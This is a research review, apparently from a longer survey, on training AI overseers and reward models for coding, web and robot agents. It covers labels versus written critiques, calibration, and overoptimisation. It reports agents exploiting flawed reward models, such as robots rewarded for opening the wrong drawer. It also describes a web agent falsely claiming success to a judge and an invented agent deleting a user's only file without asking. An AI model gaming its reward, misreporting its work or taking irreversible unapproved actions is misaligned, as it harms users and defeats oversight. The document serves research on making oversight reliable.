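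### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Before these experiments, Shum and colleagues had trained the two early overseers, A and B. Their selection gains were nearly equal, but A's AUROC was 0.095 higher and its calibration error was about a third of B's. When each overseer supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

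Both had learned from 20,000 trajectories, but their data differed in three ways:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents | Mixed | Claude only |
| Sources | Mixed | SWE-rebench only |

The comparison therefore can't show which difference caused the collapse, and neither can the separate experiments. Their combined effects on AUROC predict a lead of about 0.03 for A, roughly a third of the actual gap. The effects may reinforce each other, or results may vary a good deal between training runs. If results vary that much, the gains of 0.02 from mixing agents are less convincing.

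Selection uses only the highest score, so it can hide weaknesses in a judge that affect reinforcement learning, which uses every score. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its score. If a failure scores higher than a success, training reinforces the failure more than the success. This happens in a fraction 1 − AUROC of success-failure pairs.

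The team also argues that calibrated scores give the right training signal on average, but calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and an overseer scores every attempt 0.60. The overseer is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent learns nothing because all its attempts get the same reward.

Poor calibration can also be harmless. For each task, the team's training method takes 16 attempts, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the overseer's score is the whole reward, halving every score doesn't change the result, though it may sharply increase calibration error. Errors do harm when they change the relative scores of attempts at the same bug. The collapse is good evidence that selection gains are an insufficient test, but weaker evidence that poor calibration caused it.

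The main training experiment used a hybrid reward. An attempt earned SWE-RM's score plus 1 if the patch passed the tests, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A passing attempt therefore never earned less than a failing one, even when SWE-RM misjudged them. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agent solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% when training used only the tests. With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved faster at first but less later.

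The agents were also tested on four other benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated overseer | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The overseer in the last row was trained on 5,000 of Claude's attempts. It was about as good as SWE-RM at selection but had a lower AUROC and worse calibration, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either. The table shows that the damage extends to other kinds of coding work, but not how accurately SWE-RM would judge attempts at those tasks, since the agents had finished training before they took these tests.

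Gains of this size may not require a separate reward model. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the agent compare pairs of its own failed attempts, with a correct patch for reference. The better attempts earned a bonus of up to 0.15 and the worse ones an equivalent penalty, so a failed attempt could never outrank a successful one. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter agent solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when trained on tests alone. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the gain. Some of the benefit of a learned reward may come from distinguishing better failures from worse ones, which test results can't do.

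A weak overseer doesn't always make training collapse. Zeng and colleagues started with an agent that solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 47.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual. Training with the DeepSWE overseer left it at 60.6% and 47.3%. Training with Dockerless, which had a higher AUROC, raised the scores to 62.0% and 50.0%, close to the 62.4% and 51.3% reached with real tests. But training lasted only 50 steps, which may have been too few for the agent to find and exploit the weaker overseer's mistakes.

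## Labelled actions compared with written feedback

A label records that an action was bad, while written feedback can also explain why. An overseer that has learned the reason may apply it to actions for which it has no example, so a few sentences could make up for some gaps in the labelled examples. The best-controlled experiment partly supports this. Written reasons helped a reward model a great deal when its labelled examples were ambiguous, but much less in one setting where more varied examples had removed most of the ambiguity. Most other comparisons also change the language model or how much it reasons before its verdict, so they can't isolate the effect of the written feedback.

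### One deleted file, recorded in three ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the only copy of a large contract file without asking. The table shows three invented records of this mistake and what each implies about a case missing from the data, in which an agent emails a client without asking.

| Form | Record | Implication for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Situation: disk almost full. Action: delete the contract. Label: −1 | Nothing definite |
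| Critique | "The agent deleted the only copy without asking, and the user can't get it back." | Probably bad, since nobody can take back a sent email either |
| Principle | "Ask before doing anything that can't be undone." | Bad |

The label fits many rules, such as "never delete files", "leave contracts alone" and "get permission for anything irreversible". Only the last applies to the email. A developer can eliminate the other two by labelling more actions. A deletion that the user approved, labelled +1, eliminates "never delete files", and an unapproved deletion of the user's only wedding photos, labelled −1, shows that the problem isn't limited to contracts. But someone has to think of each contrast and find an example, whereas the critique eliminates several wrong rules at once.

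The written feedback has gaps too. The critique mentions a missing backup and a missing permission, but it's unclear whether either alone would have made the action wrong. The principle is too broad if the overseer takes it literally, because the agent would then have to ask before sending an email the user had just dictated. The principle also doesn't cover reversible harm, such as making a private folder public for an hour.

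The overseer must already have learned that a sent email is irreversible, because neither the critique nor the principle includes this fact. A language model learns it in pretraining. The logistic classifiers in the Camera Dropbox experiment had no such knowledge and couldn't have used a critique at all. But a model that has learned enough to apply the critique may not need it, since it could infer from the label alone what was wrong with the deletion. This makes it hard to separate the effect of written data from the effect of pretraining.

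### Three uses of words

Research on language feedback often combines three techniques. Developers can train an overseer on written feedback, which changes its weights. They can also put a written principle in a pretrained model's instructions each time it judges something, or let the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, which gives it more computation for each case even without written feedback.

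Training an overseer on written critiques and having it reason before it answers are separate choices. An overseer trained on critiques can output only a score, and a model that has never seen a critique can reason before it answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one verifier to give only a final verdict, another to give a verdict on every step, and a third to write a reason before each verdict. *GenPRM* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that only reason from those that write and run code before deciding.

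### Training on reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help in training. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, they trained reward models on the same comparisons with and without reasons. A simulated robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the training data for picking up a cube and always blue in the data for placing one in a bin, so a reward model can fit either task by colour alone. The reason given is always that the cube is larger. The test swaps the colours.

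The reward model turns a trajectory τ into a list of numbers φ and scores it as φ · θ, where θ is a fixed language model's embedding of the task description. The researchers' method, ReCouPLe, embeds the reason as ψ and splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

φ₁ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ₂ = φ − φ₁

The score splits in the same way, into r₁ = φ₁ · θ and r₂ = φ₂ · θ. Training makes r₁ predict the preference under the Bradley-Terry model. The stricter of two versions also adds the penalty

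[r₂(τ) − r₂(τ′)]²

so that everything unrelated to the reason has to score about the same for both trajectories. When the reward model judges new trajectories, it uses the full score and gets no reason, so any benefit comes from training.

The team compared this with a simpler way of using the reasons, which adds a second training target but no penalty. The table gives average accuracy after the colour swap, with the cubes described by either numbers or images.

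| Training tasks and input | No reasons | Reasons as an extra target | Strict ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, numbers | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Four tasks, numbers | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Two tasks, images | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Four tasks, images | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

With two tasks and numerical input, written reasons raised accuracy by 17 points, but only when the training method used them properly. With four tasks, the reward model without reasons did almost as well as ReCouPLe. The extra tasks also helped with image input, but there the reasons added another 28 points. Colour is probably harder to ignore in an image than in a list of measurements. Written reasons and more varied labelled data can therefore partly substitute for each other, and how well they do so depends on how easily the model comes to rely on the wrong feature.

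Adding more labels without reasons was a poor substitute for including reasons. In the two-task experiment with numbers, 2,000 comparisons per task without reasons gave an average accuracy of 73%, while 200 with reasons gave 74%. If people had written the reasons, collecting them would have been worthwhile as long as a comparison with a reason cost less than ten times as much as one without. In another test, the team attached reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons and kept most of the benefit.

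These figures probably overstate the benefit of written feedback, though. The same reason applied to every comparison, so the researchers in effect added one correct sentence to the whole dataset, which is closer to stating a principle than to collecting critiques. A program supplied that sentence at no cost, but people would sometimes give a wrong reason or leave out the one that mattered, and this method would then teach the reward model to ignore the feature it needed.

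A second experiment used more varied reasons, such as keeping a firm grip or getting past a wall. The reward models learned from three robot tasks and then judged a fourth, picking up a puck and placing it with no wall in the way. Accuracy on this unseen task was 54.7% without reasons, 55.3% with the simpler method and 66.3% with strict ReCouPLe. This is direct evidence that reasons can carry over to a new task, but the test had only 100 pairs, and strict ReCouPLe was still a weak judge, wrong on about a third of them.

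### Language Feedback Models

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's comments to train a small model to judge an agent's actions. GPT-4 read stretches of 20 steps from the agent's attempts and listed the steps that helped with the task. The team converted these lists into yes-or-no labels and trained a model with 770 million parameters to predict them. The agent then made more attempts and learned to imitate the actions it had taken that the small model approved.

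They tested this on household chores in ALFWorld, experiments in ScienceWorld and navigation in Touchdown. In Touchdown, the agent follows directions through Google Street View, and a program describes the images in words. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Training of the agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
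| Plus actions proposed by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Plus its own actions, if the feedback model approved | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, with a round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

The last row measures transfer to new environments, because the feedback model had learned only from the training environments. Its approval was still accurate enough to raise the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 12 points over demonstrations alone.

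The second and third rows compare two ways of using 100,000 output tokens from GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 what the agent should do made the agent worse on two of the three benchmarks, while asking which actions had helped made the agent slightly better on all three. GPT-4 was a poor agent in these environments, completing at most 3.2% of the tasks when it acted alone. But it could often recognise a useful step after seeing the result, so its feedback was a judgement in hindsight rather than approval.

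Zhong and colleagues removed most of the language from GPT-4's feedback before training, so their language feedback model learned from labels. They also trained a version on GPT-4's explanations. Its agreement with GPT-4's verdicts, measured by F1, was a little over one point lower on each benchmark. This version gave its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't help it decide a particular case. Explanations could help only by improving what the model learned in training, and there is no sign that they did. However, many of GPT-4's explanations merely described the step, for example by noting that the player had picked up a candle. Such a description adds little to a "yes", so the result is better evidence about uninformative explanations than about explanations that give reasons.

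In a side experiment on ALFWorld, which situations the training data covered made a much larger difference than explanations did. The researchers trained a small model to estimate how promising a situation was. When its training situations came from an agent acting at random, its estimates had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with the true values on more competent agents' situations. With the data in the same form, balancing it between promising and unpromising situations raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.75, and including situations from better agents raised it to between 0.78 and 0.85.

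### Principles in the instructions

A reward model can also take a principle as input, along with the question and answer. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built one from comments that more than 7,000 people had written about chatbot answers. A language model extracted principles, such as code readability, from each comment and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same answer had raised a similar one, which removed more than 90% of the initial 1.2 million. The reward model's score is log p(Yes) − log p(No), where Yes means the answer satisfies the principle.

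They compared it with a reward model trained on preferences between the same answers, and varied the principles in training and at the time of judging:

| Training | Principle when judging | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One principle (helpfulness) | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles | Always accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles | Chosen to suit each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

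The last two rows use the same trained model, so only the instructions can explain the difference between them. On JudgeBench, a suitable principle added 5.4 points, while training on many principles instead of one added nothing. On RM-Bench, each added about 2 points. The full method helped most on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more polished style, scoring 80.5% compared with 64.2% for the model trained on preferences. On easy pairs, the full method scored slightly lower, at 85.5% compared with 89.2%. A stated principle seems to keep the reward model from relying on style, even on easy pairs, where style favours the right answer.

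But the researchers chose each principle knowing what the category tested. A developer whose agent finds an unfamiliar shortcut may not know which principle to supply. Given the wrong principle, the overseer could correctly report that a patch is readable but miss that it deletes a test.

Other reward models that use written criteria had mixed results in the same tests. RewardAnything and R3 follow criteria that the user supplies, and RM-R1 writes its own before judging. All three scored 83% to 85% on RM-Bench but only 61% to 66% on JudgeBench, below the model trained on preferences. This is partly because they compare two answers at once, and the order of the answers can change their verdict. RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. These models are also smaller, with 8 to 32 billion parameters compared with 70 billion, so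 the figures don't show that their kind of training data is worse.

### Judges of web agents

Chatbot answers rarely have side effects, so these benchmarks can't show whether a written principle would catch the deleted file. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) came closer with *AgentRewardBench*, for which experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories by four web agents on tasks such as shopping and updating schedules. The experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. The researchers then tested 12 judges built from pretrained language models, giving them written instructions but no training on the experts' labels.

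No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge accepted as successful had failed. The benchmarks' own programmed checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes, compared with 83.1% for the best judge. One check rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park.

Side effects were much harder to detect. The detailed results are for a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small model. In the version used for the main results, it caught 70.8% of the attempts with side effects, but only 7.2% of the attempts it flagged really had any. The published percentages fit a test set of 1,106 attempts, 72 of them with side effects, which means that the judge flagged about 700 and caught 51. Flagging 700 at random would have caught about 46, so the judge did hardly better than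 chance, even though it was asked about side effects in plain words.

Much stronger models are now available and would probably do better, so the 7.2% is not a current estimate. Still, the result shows that a clear written criterion can be nearly useless to an overseer that can't recognise when it applies. An agent may click on dozens of things during a task, and the judge has to identify which clicks change something that matters.

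Some errors arose because the judge treated the agent's statements as true. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The agent's reasoning was mostly redundant for Gill and colleagues' classifiers, but it can cause errors in a judge that takes it as fact. If an agent wrote "the user won't need this contract" before deleting it, such a judge might rate the deletion as justified.

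### Reasoning and tools before the verdict

In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues trained a verifier that checks each step of a maths solution in writing before giving a verdict on it. Another language model wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched human labels. These covered about 8,000 steps. For comparison, they trained the same base model on 712,000 labelled steps to output scores directly.

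Both verifiers were trained only on maths. When each chose among 32 answers to each physics question, the verifier that reasoned scored 8 points higher than the other, and it scored 4.5 points higher on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the 8-point gap is about seven questions. Still, it is impressive that the reasoning verifier did better in two new subjects with about 1% of the labels.

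The written examples may not be the main reason for this result, though. The base model had already learned to reason through maths problems, and the version that outputs scores directly doesn't use this ability. Without further training, the base model often got stuck in loops or solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution. Training on the examples largely fixed this and raised the smallest version's score on an error-finding test by more than 70 points. It seems unlikely that 1,000 examples taught it that much mathematics, so they probably taught it how to apply what it knew. The verifier that reasons also uses far more computation per verdict, often several thousand tokens.

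Labels still mattered when the verifier learned from written checks. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered the checks by the correctness of the final answer instead of each step, they got almost twice as many examples but a clearly worse verifier. They also noticed that the verifier was more likely to mark later steps wrong after it had marked one wrong. This could be a problem when judging agents, which often make a mistake and then correct it.

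Reasoning doesn't improve every kind of judgement. The *RLBFF* team also trained a version of their reward model that reasons before giving its verdict. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness, and beat the direct version on both. But on a benchmark of other principles, such as clarity and avoiding repetition, it scored 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for the direct version. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness. The two versions started from different language models, so reasoning may not explain either difference.

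Some verifiers also use tools. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that can run Python while it checks a maths solution, working forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer. The table shows how often different overseers picked a correct answer from 128 candidates on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Overseer | Training as an overseer | Correct choices |
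|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters) | Reward model that outputs a score | 55.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None, only instructions | 72.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Reasoning with Python | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None, only instructions | 45.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Reasoning with Python | 60.6% |

The trained Qwen verifier beat a reward model more than ten times its size by 23.6 points, but a Qwen model of the same size as the verifier, given only instructions, already beat that reward model by 17 points. The verifier's lead is therefore weaker evidence for reasoning with tools than it looks. The choice of base model also made an 18.4-point difference between the two trained verifiers, more than training added to either. A comparison between a label-trained overseer and a reasoning one can therefore mostly measure what the underlying models learned before they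 were trained to judge.

Python suits maths because a calculation has a checkable answer. Judging the deleted contract would require other tools, such as a search for a backup or for a message in which the user gave permission to delete it. These tools would supply facts that the trajectory may not contain and that better training data or longer reasoning cannot provide.

### Feedback on unfamiliar dynamics

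Written feedback can only be as good as its author's understanding of what an action does. Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, tested pretrained language models' understanding of actions in six simulated environments. They compared the models' answers with correct feedback computed from an optimal or expert policy. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, at choosing the better of two actions and at judging whether a single action was the best available.

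| Environment | Better of two actions | Best action or not |
|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff on a grid | 100% | 98% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 98% | 100% |
| Crossing four rooms | 75% | 81% |
| Household chores in text | 83% | 76% |
| Crafting tools to find a diamond | 89% | 91% |
| Lifting an object with a robot arm | 56% | 46% |

R1 was nearly perfect in the simplest worlds but close to chance with the robot arm, where it had to judge small movements from a written list of coordinates. Models that could see an image of the scene did better at this kind of judgement. Larger models and those trained to reason were generally more accurate, but not with the arm. There, a Llama model without reasoning training had the best score for choosing between two actions, at 67%.

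Labelled examples helped on some tasks but not all. In the crafting game, the same Llama model chose the better action 51% of the time without examples, and 93% of the time when its instructions included a few situations with the correct feedback. The examples evidently gave it knowledge of the game's rules that it had lacked. In the four-room task, its accuracy fell by 5 points with examples.

This test required more precision than many overseers need. A model has to predict a movement's consequences precisely to judge whether it is the best one available, but it needs only a rough idea of the consequences to object to an unapproved deletion. The results are a warning mainly about work whose consequences are hard to describe in words.

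*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Xi, He and colleagues, is sometimes relevant to this debate because it varied how informative and diverse the language was. Across four environments, average performance rose from 38% without language to 48% with comments on past actions and advice on the next one, and to 58% when GPT-4 varied the wording. But the study trained agents rather than overseers, and the agents also received feedback during the test, including hints based on an expert's next action. Following such advice is a different skill from judging an unfamiliar action without help.

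### The missing comparison

No known study holds the base model, the number of judgements and the labelling cost fixed while changing only the form of the data. Hwang and colleagues come closest, as they used the same comparisons and the same kind of reward model, but their reasons cost nothing and were always correct. The *RLBFF* team used the same answers for both kinds of training, but a comment of 50 to 250 words takes much longer to write than a preference takes to record. The reasoning verifiers had fewer labels but used more computation when judging.

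If a critique takes longer than a label, an experiment can't match both the number of judgements and the annotation time, so a good experiment needs two comparisons. Suppose a label takes 30 seconds, and a label with a critique takes three minutes. In 100 hours, annotators could produce either 12,000 labels or 2,000 labels with critiques. The researcher would train one overseer on each set, and a third on the 2,000 labels without their critiques. Comparing the two overseers trained on the same 2,000 labels would show the effect of adding critiques. Comparing the critique-trained overseer with the one trained on 12,000 labels would show whether writing critiques is a better use of annotators' time than labelling more actions.

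All of these overseers should start from the same language model and give a score without writing out any reasoning. A fourth should learn from the same critiques, but with each one moved to a different action that has the same label. If it does as well as the overseer trained on correctly matched critiques, the content of the critiques made no difference. The researcher should also test the base model without further training, both with and without a written principle in its instructions, to measure what pretraining provides. A separate round could let every overseer reason before scoring.

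The training data would contain only actions on files, and the test would use emails, payments and public posts. Each test pair should contain the same action with and without the user's permission, so that an overseer that marks down every email scores no better than 50%. About 900 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%, and fewer may be enough because all the overseers judge the same pairs. The researcher should train each overseer several times.

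Permission is a familiar idea, though, so a strong language model might get nearly every pair right before it is trained as an overseer. A second version of the experiment should use an arbitrary rule that the model can't have learned in pretraining, for instance that agents may act without asking only on projects whose code ends in 7. Suppose one overseer is trained on labels with critiques that state the rule, and another on the same labels alone. If only the first applies the rule to emails, the difference must come from the critiques.

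## Training an agent against the overseer to find its errors

A test set shows how an overseer scores behaviour already collected, and each kind of behaviour counts in proportion to how often it occurs there. Training an agent against the overseer makes high-scoring attempts more common, including bad ones that the overseer overrates, so an error that barely affects the test result can appear in a large share of the trained agent's attempts. The agent may also find behaviour that the test set lacks, as the robot arm that learned to spin did. To catch both problems, researchers can train an agent against the overseer and then measure what it does without relying on the overseer's scores.

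### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of what can go wrong when a language model trains against a learned reward. The learned score keeps rising, while a separate "gold" measure of quality rises at first and then falls, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. A developer who can track the gold measure can stop training when it peaks.

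Later work examines whether a benchmark can predict which overseers will stay reliable when an agent is trained against them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) warns that a reward function with low prediction error can still produce a poor policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) both find that accuracy at ranking fixed examples only imperfectly predicts the results of training.

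Results from robotics look more encouraging. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of a reward model at different stages of its training, using held-out attempts at three simulated tasks, and then trained robot agents with each version. The more accurate versions tended to produce more successful agents (correlation 0.83). But this mostly compares well-trained reward models with half-trained ones, so it is weaker evidence about how to choose between two finished models of similar accuracy.

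They also used two finished reward models to train agents on a physical robot. On their benchmark, where scores run from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.67 for their own RoboReward 8B and 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Agents trained with RoboReward moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 50% of trials and opened a drawer in 80%. On the same two tasks, agents trained with Gemini's rewards succeeded in 10% and 45% of trials, and those trained with a person's rewards in 75% and 90%. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. The version of their reward model that best ranked failed, partial and successful attempts also trained agents fastest, though the comparison covered only two tasks.

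These comparisons measured how often the agents succeeded, not whether their remaining failures had changed. Liang and colleagues had already noticed such a change. RoboReward often gave the highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, and training then reinforced the mistake. Their own model, Robometer, achieved 85% success in the same experiment, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

### Opening the wrong drawer

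*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Robometer has the same fault. In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and opens the upper drawer by more than another 20 mm. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so counting these failures doesn't depend on Robometer.

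Robometer receives the instruction and eight images from the attempt, and the probability of success it gives for the last image is the agent's reward. The agent is a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by refining random noise. Before this experiment, it had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each run then trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts. For comparison, other runs used the true result as the reward, measured by how far open the middle drawer ended up. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per trained agent.

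| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True result | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points is well within the margin of error, so training on the true result raised only success. The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, because wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five runs with the true result. Both sets of runs used the same task, starting policy and training method, which leaves the reward as the cause.

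The count of wrong-object failures also leaves out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. The share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the true result.

Robometer's published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of attempts at the drawer task, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. A robot following the recipe would therefore often stop with the wrong drawer open.

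A developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement, with no collapse and no peak at which to stop. The coding reward model made training collapse, which was at least a visible warning.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained agents on a physical robot arm and matching cabinet, with no further training:

| Agent | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
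| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true result | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The difference of 14.2 points between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25, so the direction is clear but the size is not. All the training took place in simulation, which means that these trials show the bad habit carrying over to a real robot, not a real robot acquiring it. But Robometer makes the same error on real video. On the untrained agent's trials, its average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures. (The first two averages come from only 10 and 13 trials.)

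### The AUROC of 0.850

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for distinguishing successes from failures, but only 0.539 for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. The interval for the second figure includes 0.5, so Robometer may have done no better than chance on that comparison.

Both figures can be right because the failure in each success-failure pair is either a wrong-object failure or some other kind. If A is the AUROC for all failures, then

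A = λ × A(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × A(other)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy had 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures, so λ = 14.1 / (14.1 + 68.7) = 0.17. Substituting the two known values gives

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × A(other)

and therefore A(other) ≈ 0.91. Luo and colleagues also calculated this figure directly and got 0.914. In most of the other failures the robot makes little progress, which Robometer recognises easily, and these cases make up 83% of the average.

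Even a much worse overseer could have passed. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, A(wrong-object) would have been zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something similar happened in a second drawer experiment, which started from a policy already trained against both reward models. Across its 20,992 attempts, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but A(wrong-object) was 0.372, worse than guessing. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

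The test data contained the errors in both cases. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, so a separate AUROC for that kind of failure would have revealed the problem.

### Which outcomes grow

Training increased wrong-object failures even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes on average, at 0.61 compared with 0.64. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Most of the agent's attempts were these other failures, and replacing one with a wrong-object failure raised the reward nearly as much as replacing it with a success.

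Luo and colleagues derive a rule from the formula for training with a KL penalty, in which the starting probability of each attempt is multiplied by e^(r/β). Averaging over all attempts with the same outcome c gives

p(c) = p₀(c) × [average of e^(r/β) for outcome c] / [average of e^(r/β) for all attempts]

When the penalty weight β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (average score for c − average score overall) / β]

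An outcome thus becomes more common if it scores above the average, even if success scores higher. The results of the second drawer experiment are consistent with this. Luo and colleagues compared the same 2,560 test situations before and after training with Robometer. In 302 of them, another kind of failure became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 went from success to a wrong-object failure.

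With a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter more than the averages. The rough calculation below uses the starting rates from the second experiment and gives every attempt that experiment's average score for its outcome, which was 0.70 for wrong-object failures, 0.63 for successes and about 0.13 for other failures.

| Penalty weight β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
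| Before training | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

The success column rises and then falls, as is typical of overoptimisation. Wrong-object failures rise from the start, long before success begins to fall.

Luo and colleagues also observed the later stage in a more restricted kind of training, which kept the agent's network fixed and trained only a selector that chose among 24 preset noise sequences. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A second run ended almost identically.

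In the restricted experiments, only 11 of the 29 combinations of task, reward model and training run had a clear increase in wrong-object failures. The formula's predictions tracked the measured changes well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures in the 26 combinations where the researchers could calculate predictions. This result is a little less impressive because they set the strength of the penalty to match the rise in reward that each run had achieved.

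### Predicting the result of a stacking task

A new task gave the rule a harder test. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a near-red or blue decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position. A robot that favours one position will stack whichever cube is there, so stacking the decoy competes directly with stacking the target. The average score for stacking the decoy should therefore be compared with the average score for stacking the target, rather than with the average over all attempts.

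Robometer gave a stack a higher score when the robot had taken the cube from the second position, whether that cube was red or near-red. Before training agents on any of three layouts, Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the decoy was in that position.

| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training with Robometer |
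|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two layouts without an increase, success rose to 88% and 84%. The first two rows differ only in which cube is where, but the same overseer produced a good agent in one and a bad agent in the other. A developer who had tried only the second layout would have concluded that Robometer was safe for this task.

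### A check before training

To apply this rule before training, a developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores the attempts with the overseer. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos.

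The check correctly predicted the result in all nine main studies. Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. The other two concern Robometer on the drawer task, where they already knew the results.

The check works only for kinds of failure that someone has labelled and that the starting policy sometimes produces. The developer also has to know which outcomes compete. In the stacking task, most attempts left no stack and the average score was only about 0.3, so comparing wrong stacks with that average could have raised false alarms. The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because full training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

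Still, the check measures something that overall accuracy does not. Across the restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the difference between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average score correlated at 0.80 with the later increase in those failures. The AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures correlated with that increase at only 0.10. There were only five such runs, so neither correlation is precise.

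### Repairing the reward with new images

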